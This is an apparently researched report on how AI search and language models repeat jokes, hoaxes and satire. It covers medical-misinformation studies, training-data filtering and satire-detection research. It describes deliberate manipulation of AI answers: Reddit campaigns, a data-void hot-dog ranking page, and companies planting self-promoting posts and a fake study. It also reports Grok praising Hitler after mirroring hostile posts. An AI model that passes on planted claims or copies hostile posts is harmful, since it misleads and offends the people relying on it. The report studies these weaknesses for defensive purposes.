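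When asked the plain question, the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the myths from Reddit, Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. Across all three kinds of text, they accepted about 32%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct.

The comparison between notes and posts cannot support that conclusion by itself, because the two sets contained different claims. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical evidence, mistakenly describes the Reddit set as the same claims in a more casual style. The physicians had made up the recommendations in the notes, and many sounded harmless, such as drinking cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. The Reddit posts repeated well-known myths,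 including one about putting garlic in the rectum. A model has probably seen some of those myths refuted many times in training, so it could do much better on the posts than on the notes even if tone made no difference.

The faulty arguments are a fairer test because the false claim stays the same while the framing changes. Acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and to 34% when it warned that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. The comparison is still imperfect, since the sample prompts that Science-Based Medicine quotes also ask different questions. One asks whether the text contains anything incorrect, and the other asks whether the statement is correct.

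GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims. It dates from 2024, and current models would probably accept fewer. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones, so a hospital cannot assume that a specialised model is safer. Every prompt in the study asked the model to judge the text, so error rates could be higher when a user only asks for a summary of a discharge note.

None of the texts was a joke, so the study is more relevant to hoaxes than to satire. It suggests that a casual tone can be a reason for suspicion, but a formal tone is not evidence of sincerity, because a hoaxer can choose any style. A system that distrusted forum posts and trusted clinical prose would have rejected the glue comment and accepted bixonimania. A human reviewer might miss the error too. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language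 shielding" for false claims in medical wording, and argues that readers take the wording as a sign of credibility.

### A steakhouse and a hot-dog contest

A prank with much lower stakes began on Reddit's London forum in autumn 2024, when a user complained that influencers had ruined a sandwich place in Borough Market, according to Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI to Keep Tourists Out*. Another user suggested that influencers should try the "awesome steak sandwich" at Angus Steakhouse, a chain that Londoners have long mocked as a tourist trap. Others joined in and recommended Angus Steakhouse to visitors who asked where to eat, hoping that AI search tools would repeat the advice and keep tourists away from better restaurants.

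Individual comments in this campaign contained no cue that they were jokes. Each praised a real restaurant for a common dish, and only someone who knew the chain's reputation or had seen the same answer in many threads could recognize the joke.

London Centric's *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse* reported about three weeks after the first posts that the attempt to influence AI recommendations had failed. Around the same time, the praise was showing up in Google's ordinary search results but apparently not in AI Overviews. Most likely, people have written so much about London's restaurants that a few weeks of joking on one forum made little difference. The restaurant's owners did more than any AI system to turn the joke into a plain claim when they put the line about the best steak sandwich in London on electronic billboards.

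The campaign also exposed a weakness in how Reddit promotes itself. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said the site stands out as the rest of the web fills with AI-written text, because people want to hear from other people. Harding, who covered the campaign for Ars Technica, pointed out that people also write low-quality content, and that AI companies may train on it as if it were fact.

The hot-dog article was a more successful prank, although it had a single author and started with a single page. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked.

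Germain's page had no competition because it filled a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject. He also wrote about imaginary traffic police who were brilliant with hula hoops. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during their interview in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an AI Overview named one of them, a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops.

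Katie Notopoulos, the journalist who had eaten the glue pizza, tried a rival prank. She published an article naming herself the champion based on a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then because other blogs had written about it, and he had written a BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, his debunking strengthened the claim, much as news reports about glue on pizza helped bring that advice back.

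Both pranks were harmless, but the same difference applies to more serious subjects. Bixonimania spread after so little effort partly because the illness was invented, so there was no large medical literature to contradict the false claims, as there would be for a common illness.

### Hostile posts and Grok

AI systems sometimes pick up the attitude of whatever people are already posting, even when nobody has planted text for them. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. xAI, the company behind Grok, apologised later that week and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including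 extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* more specifically attributes the behaviour to an outdated instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was reading.

xAI stressed that the fault was not in the underlying language model. The company had a reason to prefer that explanation, since it can replace an instruction in an afternoon but would need much longer to retrain a model. A brief outburst that started with an update does fit the explanation, though it doesn't rule out a weakness in the model that the instruction brought out.

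Grok had mistaken jokes for facts in the Klay Thompson case, but here it copied the manner of the posts. Some of the posters were probably trolling and others sincere, but telling them apart would not have helped, because Grok should not have adopted either group's views. The remedy was to make Grok respond to posts rather than imitate them. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system.

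### Pranks and paid promotion

Germain chose a silly subject to draw attention to a commercial problem. Search specialist Lily Ray had told him that companies were using similar methods to promote themselves. He told Pierre-Louis about research in which roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product or service cited a company's own blog post, with that company in first place. He also found that an answer about a medical product relied on a fake study published by a company.

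Reddit is an obvious place for the same kind of promotion, because search engines value its posts as first-hand experience. If the owners of Angus Steakhouse had praised their own sandwich there under false names, the comments would have looked almost the same as the ones that Londoners wrote as a joke. The text alone would not tell a moderator which kind of campaign it was. The available defences therefore work unevenly:

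| Defence | Hoax with open jokes, such as bixonimania | Joke campaign, such as Angus Steakhouse | Hidden advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for humour in the text | Works if the system reads the whole text | Little use, because each comment looks sincere | No use |
| Checking whether sources are independent | Works, since one team wrote all the early sources | Difficult, since many real people took part | Works if the accounts or sites share an owner |
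| Asking who would profit | No use | Misleading, because suspicion falls on the restaurant | Often the best clue |
| Giving no answer when only one source exists | Works until others repeat the claim | No use, because there are many comments | Works for obscure products |
| Correcting the answer after the author owns up | Works, but may take years | Works, because users discussed the joke openly | Rarely possible |

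With a rule against manipulation, nobody needs to decide whether the author was joking. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, although Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. But the attempts are hard to find. Germain's article was one page on a little-visited personal website, and the Angus comments came from ordinary users who each wrote a sentence or two.

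Pranksters usually reveal their hoaxes eventually, because most of the fun is in telling people. Germain wrote about his for the BBC, and Osmanovic Thunström discussed hers with Nature. A company that plants text has no reason to confess, and if a filter catches the text, the company can pay someone to write a new version. An operator that can use only one of these defences would do better to check who is behind a claim than to build a joke detector. A joke detector would miss hidden advertising and would also have missed the steakhouse campaign.

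## Deciding what humorous text to keep in training data

Blocking a page stops a search tool from quoting it, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the page in training. Developers therefore have to decide what to do with humorous text before training starts. They make this decision for billions of documents, mostly with automatic rules that weren't designed with jokes in mind.

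### From a web page to training text

The best descriptions of these rules come from open projects, because most companies publish only an outline of their training data. One such project is DCLM, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe in *DataComp-LM*. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took everything it had gathered before 2023, about 200 billion documents. Building a training set from them took four steps:

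1. **Text extraction.** A program strips menus, adverts and code from each page and keeps what looks like the main text.
2. **Rule-based cleaning.** Simple checks remove spam and garbled pages.
3. **Duplicate removal.** Another program deletes repeated and nearly identical text.
4. **Quality scoring.** A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores each document, and the top 10% stay.

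The first step, extracting the text from a web page, can remove the publisher's name, the most important cue that an article is satire. Li, Fang and colleagues ran three extraction programs on the same New York Times page, a 1990 list of flea markets. The loosest kept the newspaper's name along with the whole menu. The one they adopted kept an archive notice with the name and the date. The strictest began at the first sentence of the article and left out both the name and the date. An *Onion* article could lose its publisher's name if it went through the strictest program.

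Developers have a good reason to strip pages, because models trained on text from the two stricter programs scored 24.1 and 24.5 on a group of standard tests, compared with 20.7 for the loosest. DCLM stores each page's web address in a separate field, so a developer can look up the source, but in ordinary training the model receives only the text.

Rule-based cleaning removes little satire, because a deadpan article is well-formed prose. Duplicate removal helps more, because it reduces many copies of a joke to one, which makes the model less likely to memorise it. But it misses rewritten versions, such as the news agency's account of Cwmbran's roundabouts. It also compares only the wording, so if *The Onion*'s rock article and ResFrac's copy both turned up, it could keep ResFrac's copy instead of the original.

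### When votes stand in for quality

A joke is most likely to be mistaken for good material when text is scored for quality, because some of the most influential filters depend on Reddit votes. OpenAI built WebText, the training data for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. A popular satirical article would easily meet this threshold, which OpenAI described as a rough sign that readers had found a link interesting, educational or just funny.

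Later projects used pages that Reddit users liked as a model of good writing. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open collection of the same name, whose builders filtered web pages with a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary pages from those in OpenWebText2, a public collection built on the same principle as WebText. They kept about 24% of the pages they scored. A page could pass this filter without any votes if its wording resembled that of pages Reddit users liked.

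DCLM's classifier learned from 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples were AI-written instructions and answers. The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the builders took the highest-scoring answer if it had at least five points and the thread had at least three comments. If two answers tied, they took the longer one.

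Under such a rule, the glue comment's eight upvotes would have cleared the five-point minimum, but the rule would have picked the thread's top comment, which sensibly blamed too much sauce. If the joke had been the top comment, it would have become an example of good text. Jokes are probably rarely the top comment on r/ExplainLikeImFive, whose rules forbid top-level replies that are only jokes, but there appears to be no published count.

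The format of these examples may have a larger effect. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that they are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, not encyclopedia or book prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way and found that it gave many well-written, informative texts a near-zero probability of being high quality. The classifier had probably learned to give low scores to news articles and other text that was not in question-and-answer form. If so, the filter would discard many *Onion* articles along with real news, and would be more likely to keep a joke written as a helpful reply.

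Developers use the filter because it works well by their usual measures. Models trained on the text it selected scored 41.0 on the main group of tests, compared with 35.7 when the filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another large training set, uses the same classifier alongside one of its own.

None of the 53 tests in DCLM checks whether a model repeats a joke as advice, so a filter could make that problem worse without lowering the score. The filters Li, Fang and colleagues compared for DCLM don't check for sincerity either. One used a language model to judge whether each text was well structured, contained useful facts and was free from harmful content. A made-up article about the health benefits of rocks could pass the first two checks, and would fail the third only if the model detected the danger.

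### Licensed posts and votes in post-training

Google's $60 million agreement with Reddit drew attention to forum posts as training data. Jokes are not necessarily a bigger problem in licensed posts than in crawled ones, because a licensed feed can include each post's score, replies and forum name, which text extraction may discard. Buyers rarely disclose whether they use these cues to identify jokes.

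Votes also matter in post-training. Developers often show a model two answers to the same question and train it to prefer the better one. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both answers are Reddit comments and the one with the higher score counts as better. If a joke has outscored a dull but correct reply, the pair trains the model to prefer the joke. The choice of forum therefore affects what the model learns to prefer, because voters on a strictly moderated science forum reward different things from voters on a general one.

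Some developers use votes only to discard text. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for *COIG-CQIA*, a collection of 45,173 Chinese instructions and answers, by dropping forum posts with very few likes. They then filtered some of the sources with GPT-4 and had human reviewers re-examine everything. Human review is feasible for a collection of that size, but not for 200 billion web pages.

### How much of the data is humour

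Nobody appears to have measured how much humour or satire is in C4, FineWeb or Dolma, three of the best-known open training sets. *Dolma* (2024) evaluates a model trained on that collection, but only on science and common-sense questions.

The closest measurement comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl by topic and format. The sample held 200 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The researchers had a large language model label some of the pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They also checked how two popular quality filters, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, changed the mix of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu's filter scores pages for educational value.

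| Kind of page | Share before filtering | After DCLM's filter | After FineWeb-Edu's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Entertainment (a topic, so it overlaps with the rows above) | 8.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The two kinds of forum page together made up about 9% of the text before filtering, 15% after DCLM's filter and under 6% after FineWeb-Edu's. The fall in news articles under DCLM's filter fits the suspicion that it gives news lower scores. The forum figures don't measure humour, because most forum posts are serious and plenty of jokes appear elsewhere. Wettig and colleagues put humour under entertainment, together with music, films and celebrities, and had no category for satire, so their classifier would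 probably have counted an *Onion* article as news.

The figures show that a developer can reduce forum text without giving up much performance. In the same study, small models averaged 55.1% on nine tests with DCLM's filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's, and 51.6% with neither. Nobody has checked whether the forum posts that remain contain proportionally fewer jokes.

### The options

A developer who wants to deal with jokes deliberately has four main options.

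| Option | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove whole sites | Articles on a satirical publisher's own pages | Copies on other sites, and forums that mix jokes with good advice |
| Remove text with a classifier | Jokes with clear cues in the wording | Deadpan jokes, and serious text that the classifier removes by mistake |
| Keep everything | The model sees many examples of how people joke | Joke advice stays in the data |
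| Keep the text with its source attached | The model can learn what kind of text each site publishes | Sites with a misleading name or a mixture of content |

Removing whole sites takes little work, and a list of well-known satirical publishers could be short. But copied satire and the occasional prank can also appear on small sites, and there are too many of those to check by hand. In the sample that Wettig and colleagues studied, about 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 documents each, while 14.7 million had fewer.

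A classifier can cover every site, but one that wrongly removed just 1% of the serious documents in a collection the size of DCLM's would discard nearly two billion of them. That may be acceptable, since DCLM's quality filter discards 90% of the documents it receives anyway. The losses would matter more if they were mainly of one kind of text, such as odd but correct household advice.

Removing jokes from training data could also make a model worse at recognising them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. If the same is true of satire, a model that had seen little of it in training would be more likely to mistake an *Onion* article for fact when a search tool returned one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility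 is a good reason to keep some humour in the general training data of a model that will use retrieval.

The case for strict removal is stronger in post-training, where a joke reply to a serious question is a direct example of the wrong behaviour and the datasets can be small enough for people to read.

### Attaching the web address

The fourth option, which researchers call metadata conditioning, puts information about a document in front of its text during training, so the model learns to predict the text given its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes the basic method. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line naming its site, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The last 10% omits this line because models trained with it throughout performed worse without it, and users don't normally type a web address before a question.

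The main benefit of including web addresses in training so far has been faster learning. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format gave no noticeable speed-up. In work by Wettig and colleagues, addresses also helped a classifier identify a page's format. It was correct 91.8% of the time with the address and text, and 88.9% with the text alone.

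A web address doesn't mark a text as a joke, so the model still has to learn from other text that *The Onion* is satirical. The address "resfrac.com" would have made the rock article look more credible. The basic recipe uses only the site's name, so Reddit posts get the same label whether they come from a medical forum or a joke forum. A full address would at least include the forum's name.

The method may also make models worse at interpreting text when the source is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial languages and found that it made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. Intent is also a hidden property, and an AI system often gets a joke as a short passage with no reliable source. A model that had learned to rely on the address might therefore do worse with the copied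 jokes that cause trouble. This extrapolates from artificial text, and none of these experiments measured whether a model keeps jokes out of its answers.

### Joke questions that improved a model

The best-known evidence for keeping humorous text comes from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum whose name means "moron forum". *RuozhiBench* (2025) describes its content as brain teasers, logic puzzles and deliberately misleading questions. *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical question: the human body is 70% water, so are seven in ten people water in disguise?

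Only 240 items in COIG-CQIA came from Ruozhiba. Liang and colleagues trained copies of the model Qwen2-7B on different parts of the collection and had GPT-4o grade the results on a range of tasks. The copy trained on Ruozhiba averaged 83.5, compared with 68.7 for the copy trained on the full collection and 53.7 for the original model. A copy trained on WikiHow, a site of sincere how-to guides, scored only 30.2. With an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, Ruozhiba's lead over the full collection shrank to less than a point, 42.7 to 41.9.

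Liang and colleagues think the riddles and verbal traps improved the model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the score may partly reflect the style of the answers. Ruozhiba was the only part of the collection for which a GPT model had written the answers, and a GPT model also did the grading. Language models tend to give higher scores to answers like their own.

They also ran an experiment that avoided this bias. They had GPT-4 identify eight features of Ruozhiba's questions, such as counterintuitive thinking, and rewrite about 13,000 exam questions to match each feature while keeping the answers the same. They then trained a Llama model on each set and gave it a multiple-choice exam. The best of the eight rewritten sets produced a score of 66.28%, compared with 66.27% for the original exam questions. This experiment used imitations of the forum's questions and a different kind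 of test from the first study, so real Ruozhiba questions might still help, but the large gain in the first study is weak evidence that they do.

Even if the gain is real, it has little bearing on harmful advice. The Ruozhiba items pair joke questions with serious answers, which is good practice for handling silly or misleading questions. The glue comment was a joke answer to a serious question. A developer could remove joke answers of that kind and still keep items like Ruozhiba's. Neither study tested what happens when such joke answers stay in the training data.

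### 4chan posts in the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues tested a more extreme form of keeping bad text by deliberately adding it. They trained small language models on C4, a fairly clean dataset, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse and trolling. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

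The reasoning was that a model needs enough examples of toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other things, which lets a developer suppress it without damaging much else. One method is steering, in which the developer finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with toxic text and shifts the activity away from that pattern while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores on one of the two tests, from 0 to 100, and lower scores are better.

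| Treatment after training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With steering, the model trained on 4chan text was much less toxic than the one trained without it, though this advantage shrank when the share of 4chan text went above 10%. Strong steering, which produced the 2.6 figure, also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering affected prediction much less.

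The study is a good argument against assuming that removing bad text always produces a better model, but it does not show that joke advice is safe to keep. Toxicity usually shows in the wording, and the researchers could score it with an automatic tool. A deadpan recommendation to eat rocks is polite and grammatical, but its claim is wrong. Steering would need a pattern that separates joke advice from sincere advice, and nobody has shown that keeping more jokes in the training data produces one. The study's models were also very small by current standards.

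The same study includes a comparison with an earlier method that is closer to labelling satire. Each training text began with a sentence describing it as toxic or non-toxic, and the trained model was then prompted with the non-toxic label. This cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on the other. A developer could try the same with "joke" and "serious" labels, but the uneven result is a reason for caution. Mayne and colleagues also found that models came to treat claims as true even when the documents containing them flagged them as false, so a label may change how a model writes more easily than it changes which claims the model treats as true.

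### Matching an answer to its training text

If a model still repeats joke advice, its developer will want to find the source text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to match a model's output with trillions of tokens of training text. The tool uses a fast index to look for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

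This would work for an answer like the one about glue, which repeated an unusual quantity exactly, but not for a paraphrase like the one about "the right rocks". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar weakness in computer code. When the variables in copied code had been renamed, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15. Each new name split the passage into short fragments that many other documents also contained, so the true source no longer ranked first.

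A match between an answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer. The same words may appear in a joke, a sincere post and a news report about the joke, and the model may have learned from all of them or produced the phrase by combining other text. A developer who wants stronger evidence has to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the answer changes, which is expensive for a large model.

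Outsiders can use this kind of tool only when the training data is open to search. It could not have settled whether Google's model had learned the glue comment, because Google does not publish its training data.

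## Detecting satire, sarcasm and jokes automatically

Developers who want to remove joke answers from training data, and operators who want a search tool to skip them, first have to find them. Nobody can read billions of pages, so both would need a detector, a program that labels a text as satirical, sarcastic or serious. A detector only has to recognise a joke when asked to check for one, but it gets no hint that the text is a joke, as it would from a request to explain one.

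### From word counts to language models

Burfoot and Baldwin (2009) introduced the task of separating satirical news from real news by computer in *Automatic Satire Detection*. They gathered 4,000 newswire articles and 233 satirical ones. So that topic alone would not distinguish the two sets, they picked a person, organisation or event from a real article and searched a dozen satirical sites for stories about it.

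Their detector looked at which words an article contained and ignored the order. In the best version, each word had a weight:

weight = |F⁻¹(s) − F⁻¹(r)|

*s* is the share of satirical articles containing the word, *r* is the share of real articles containing it, and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A word found in 60% of satirical articles and 10% of real ones would get a weight of about 1.5, while a word equally common in both would get zero. A support vector machine, a standard program for finding the boundary between two groups, then used the weighted words to classify each article as satirical or real.

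Burfoot and Baldwin also tried features closer to what a reader might notice. They counted headline words separately, checked for profanity, and measured slang by looking up each word in Wiktionary. Another feature tested whether the story was plausible. One of the satirical articles, for example, combined a missing Brazilian balloonist with Pink Floyd's flying pig. The program searched Google for pages that mentioned all the people and organisations named in an article. Many outlets usually report a real event, so a low count suggested an invented one.

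The best version caught 69 of the 100 satirical articles in the test, and about 95% of the articles it flagged were satirical. Most of its accuracy came from the weighted words, and the gains from the other features were small enough to be due to chance. The detector mostly missed subtle articles that were funny only to someone who knew a lot about the people in them. The plausibility check would also be less reliable for widely copied jokes, because every copy adds another page that mentions the same names.

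Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016) observed in *Fake News or Truth?* that satirists deliberately include cues to their deception, whereas other fabricators want readers to believe them. Their detector used five features: absurdity, humour, grammar, negative emotion and punctuation. It measured absurdity by looking for unexpected new names in a story, according to *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017). Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, give the detector's F-score as about 0.87 out of 1. The F-score combines the share of satire caught with the share of flags that are right. A detector that relies on deliberate cues has little evidence to use when a hoaxer leaves none, and Rubin told Western News (2017) that hoaxes, satire and journalistic deception would each need their own algorithm.

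Language models later replaced most of these hand-picked features. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes an early method that trained one small model on real news and another on satire. Each model then gave every sentence in a new article a surprise score, which is higher when the model predicts the words badly. A routine sentence from a real report, in which an official declines to comment on evidence, scored 3.5 with the news model and 4.5 with the satire model. A satirical sentence about a man who rakes the ocean flat so that the sun can shine through scored 6.6 and 6.5, respectively. Such a small difference is weak evidence about a single sentence, so the detector combined the scores from the whole article.

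Developers now use language models as detectors in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they take a model already trained on general text and train it further on examples labelled satirical or serious. In prompting, they describe the task to a general model and ask for a label. Researchers call this zero-shot when the prompt includes no examples. Prompting needs no labelled data, so it appeals to anyone who has to deal with a new kind of joke quickly.

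### When a detector learns the publisher

*Satirical News Detection and Analysis* reported that earlier studies usually had around 200 satirical articles, while its own collection had more than 16,000. Labelling that many by hand takes a long time, so researchers commonly label by publisher, for example by counting everything from *The Onion* as satire and everything from *The Guardian* as real. Rubin told Western News that her team had compared *The Onion* with *The New York Times* and *The Beaverton* with the *Toronto Star*.

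A detector can get these labels right without learning anything about satire, by learning how a publisher formats its datelines, which topics it covers, or which phrases its editors like. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, proposed that this explains why detectors do badly on publishers they have not seen before. They tested a remedy on German news. Their collection held 320,219 regular articles and 9,643 satirical ones, according to *FreSaDa* (2021).

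Adversarial training is meant to keep a satire detector from relying on a publisher's house style. One part of the program labels an article as satirical or real, and another part predicts the publisher from the same internal description of the article. Training adjusts that description to make the satire label more accurate and the publisher harder to identify.

*Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* reports that adversarial training made the publisher much harder to identify, while satire detection stayed about as good as before. Encouragingly, this suggests that the articles contain usable signs of satire apart from the publisher's habits. The versions with and without adversarial training had similar test scores, but the analysis found that only the one with it learned to attend to the language of satire, a difference the scores alone did not reveal.

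*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) measures how much it can help a detector to have seen a publisher in training. When the German publishers in the test had also appeared in training, the detector misclassified 11 of 11,892 regular articles and 42 of 882 satirical ones, an accuracy of 99.6%. Accuracy fell to 88.2% on publishers it had never seen. House style probably explains much of the fall, though satirists also differ in how they write jokes.

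Even on new publishers, a satire detector can score well by relying on features that have little to do with humour. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reduced each article to nine numbers, one of which was its length in sentences. Adding length raised the F-score on new satirical sites from 87.5 to 90.2 out of 100. Length depends more on a publisher's format than on its humour, and a satirist can easily write a longer article.

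The score on unfamiliar sources matters most for keeping joke advice out of answers. The glue, rock and roundabout answers came from a forum thread, a software company's website and local news, and a detector probably would not have learned any of these as sources of satire. Some jokes also have almost no stylistic features that a program could detect. McHardy and colleagues cite a German report that YouTube and Gema, a music rights organisation, had finally settled their dispute, and that every music video could be played in Germany again as long as the sound was removed. Each part reads like ordinary news, and recognising the joke requires knowing that music videos are meant to be heard.

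### Satire against fake news in WISE

Chhetri and colleagues compared ten small language models on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half satire and half fake news. The best model, MiniLM, labelled 87.58% of them correctly. TinyBERT, which has about an eighth as many parameters, labelled 82.39% correctly, so the task does not seem to need a large model. The titles averaged only 83 characters, and the researchers fine-tuned every model on titles from the same collection.

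That accuracy does not measure how often a detector would mistake sincere advice for a joke, because Chhetri and colleagues did not include any serious posts. A platform that wants to penalise fake news but not comedy needs to tell the two apart. The distinction matters much less for a system that gives advice, because it should not repeat either as fact.

Chhetri and colleagues took their labels from Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts sorted into six categories. For satire they used the "Satire/Parody" category, and for fake news they combined 5,000 titles from "Misleading Content" with 5,000 from "Manipulated Content". WISE does not explain how Fakeddit's builders assigned posts to these categories. If they did it by forum, a model could have earned much of its score by learning the style of each forum's titles, which is the same problem as learning a publisher's style. Testing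 the model on forums left out of training would settle this, but WISE does not include such a test.

### A Romanian test of current models

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent large comparison, CS-SeLeRoSa, which is built from Romanian news. It avoids the worst problem with publisher labels because people had labelled each of the 13,873 original sentences separately, so a dull sentence in a satirical article could count as serious. The original collection also replaces the names of people, places and organisations with tags, so that a model cannot detect satire just by recognising the names of satirists' usual targets.

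Smădu and colleagues then mixed English, German, French or Italian into the sentences, because many Romanians live abroad and switch languages as they talk. A program did this in four ways, from replacing random words to having a language model rewrite the sentence, and produced more than 600,000 mixed sentences. For a cleaner test, the researchers had annotators check 715 mixed versions of 50 original sentences and kept the 391 that read well enough, which they call the gold set.

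The table shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed satire against false alarms and gives satirical and serious text equal weight. On the gold set, random guessing would score about 50, and labeling everything satire about 36.

| Model | Romanian only, prompted | Mixed languages, prompted | Gold set, prompted | Gold set, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
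| GPT-5 | – | – | 61.1 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 59.6 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 59.1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 58.3 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 67.0 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 | 58.1 | – |
| RoGemma 2 9B | 60.3 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 55.0 | – |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3 | 56.0 | 50.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 44.8 | 43.0 | 65.7 |
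| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 36.1 | 67.2 |
| RoMistral 7B | 41.2 | 36.8 | 35.7 | 70.4 |

The GPT models are OpenAI's, and the names beginning with "Ro" are Romanian versions of open models. No prompted model did much better than guessing on the gold set. Gemma 3 27B labelled almost everything as satire, including 92% of the serious sentences in the full mixed set. Llama 3.1 8B and RoMistral 7B scored badly partly because almost a quarter of their replies had no valid label.

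Asking a model to reason step by step before answering raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on the Romanian sentences from 63.3 to 68.0, but lowered RoLlama's from 61.6 to 50.4. RoLlama started to find satire in ordinary remarks. It labelled a sentence about the many uses of a revolutionary invention as satirical because the tone was so optimistic, and it treated "Prompt, as always!" as ironic. A detector that made the same errors would also flag a lot of cheerful household advice.

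Fine-tuning helped every open model. It raised Gemma 4 31B's score on the gold set by nearly 11 points, to well above that of any prompted OpenAI model. The gain might be smaller on a new source, because the model may have learned something about the outlets as well as about satire. The training and test sentences came from the same collection, and Smădu and colleagues do not report a test on an outlet missing from training.

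### What the Romanian scores leave open

The ranking on the gold set is too unreliable to choose a model by. All 391 sentences are versions of the same 50, and according to Smădu and colleagues only 13 of those were serious. A model that misreads one of the 13 will probably misread many versions of it. The scores for separate languages show how unstable the results are. With one of the mixing methods, GPT-5 mini scored 66.4 on the gold sentences mixed with English and 42.7 on those mixed with German, but 70.6 and 70.2 on the full test set. German was evidently not the problem, and a different draw of 50 sentences could easily have reordered the models in the table.

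The scores were also low because the models had so little information. One of the satirical sentences, in English translation, is only a name tag and the word "contemplative", from which nobody could tell that the article was a joke. Another, about someone on a prepaid card who would get a new one after using up the internet allowance, could come from a customer's complaint. Removing the names takes away a fair cue along with an unfair one, because much political satire depends on who is supposed to have said something. Without them, Burfoot and Baldwin's plausibility check would have nothing to search for.

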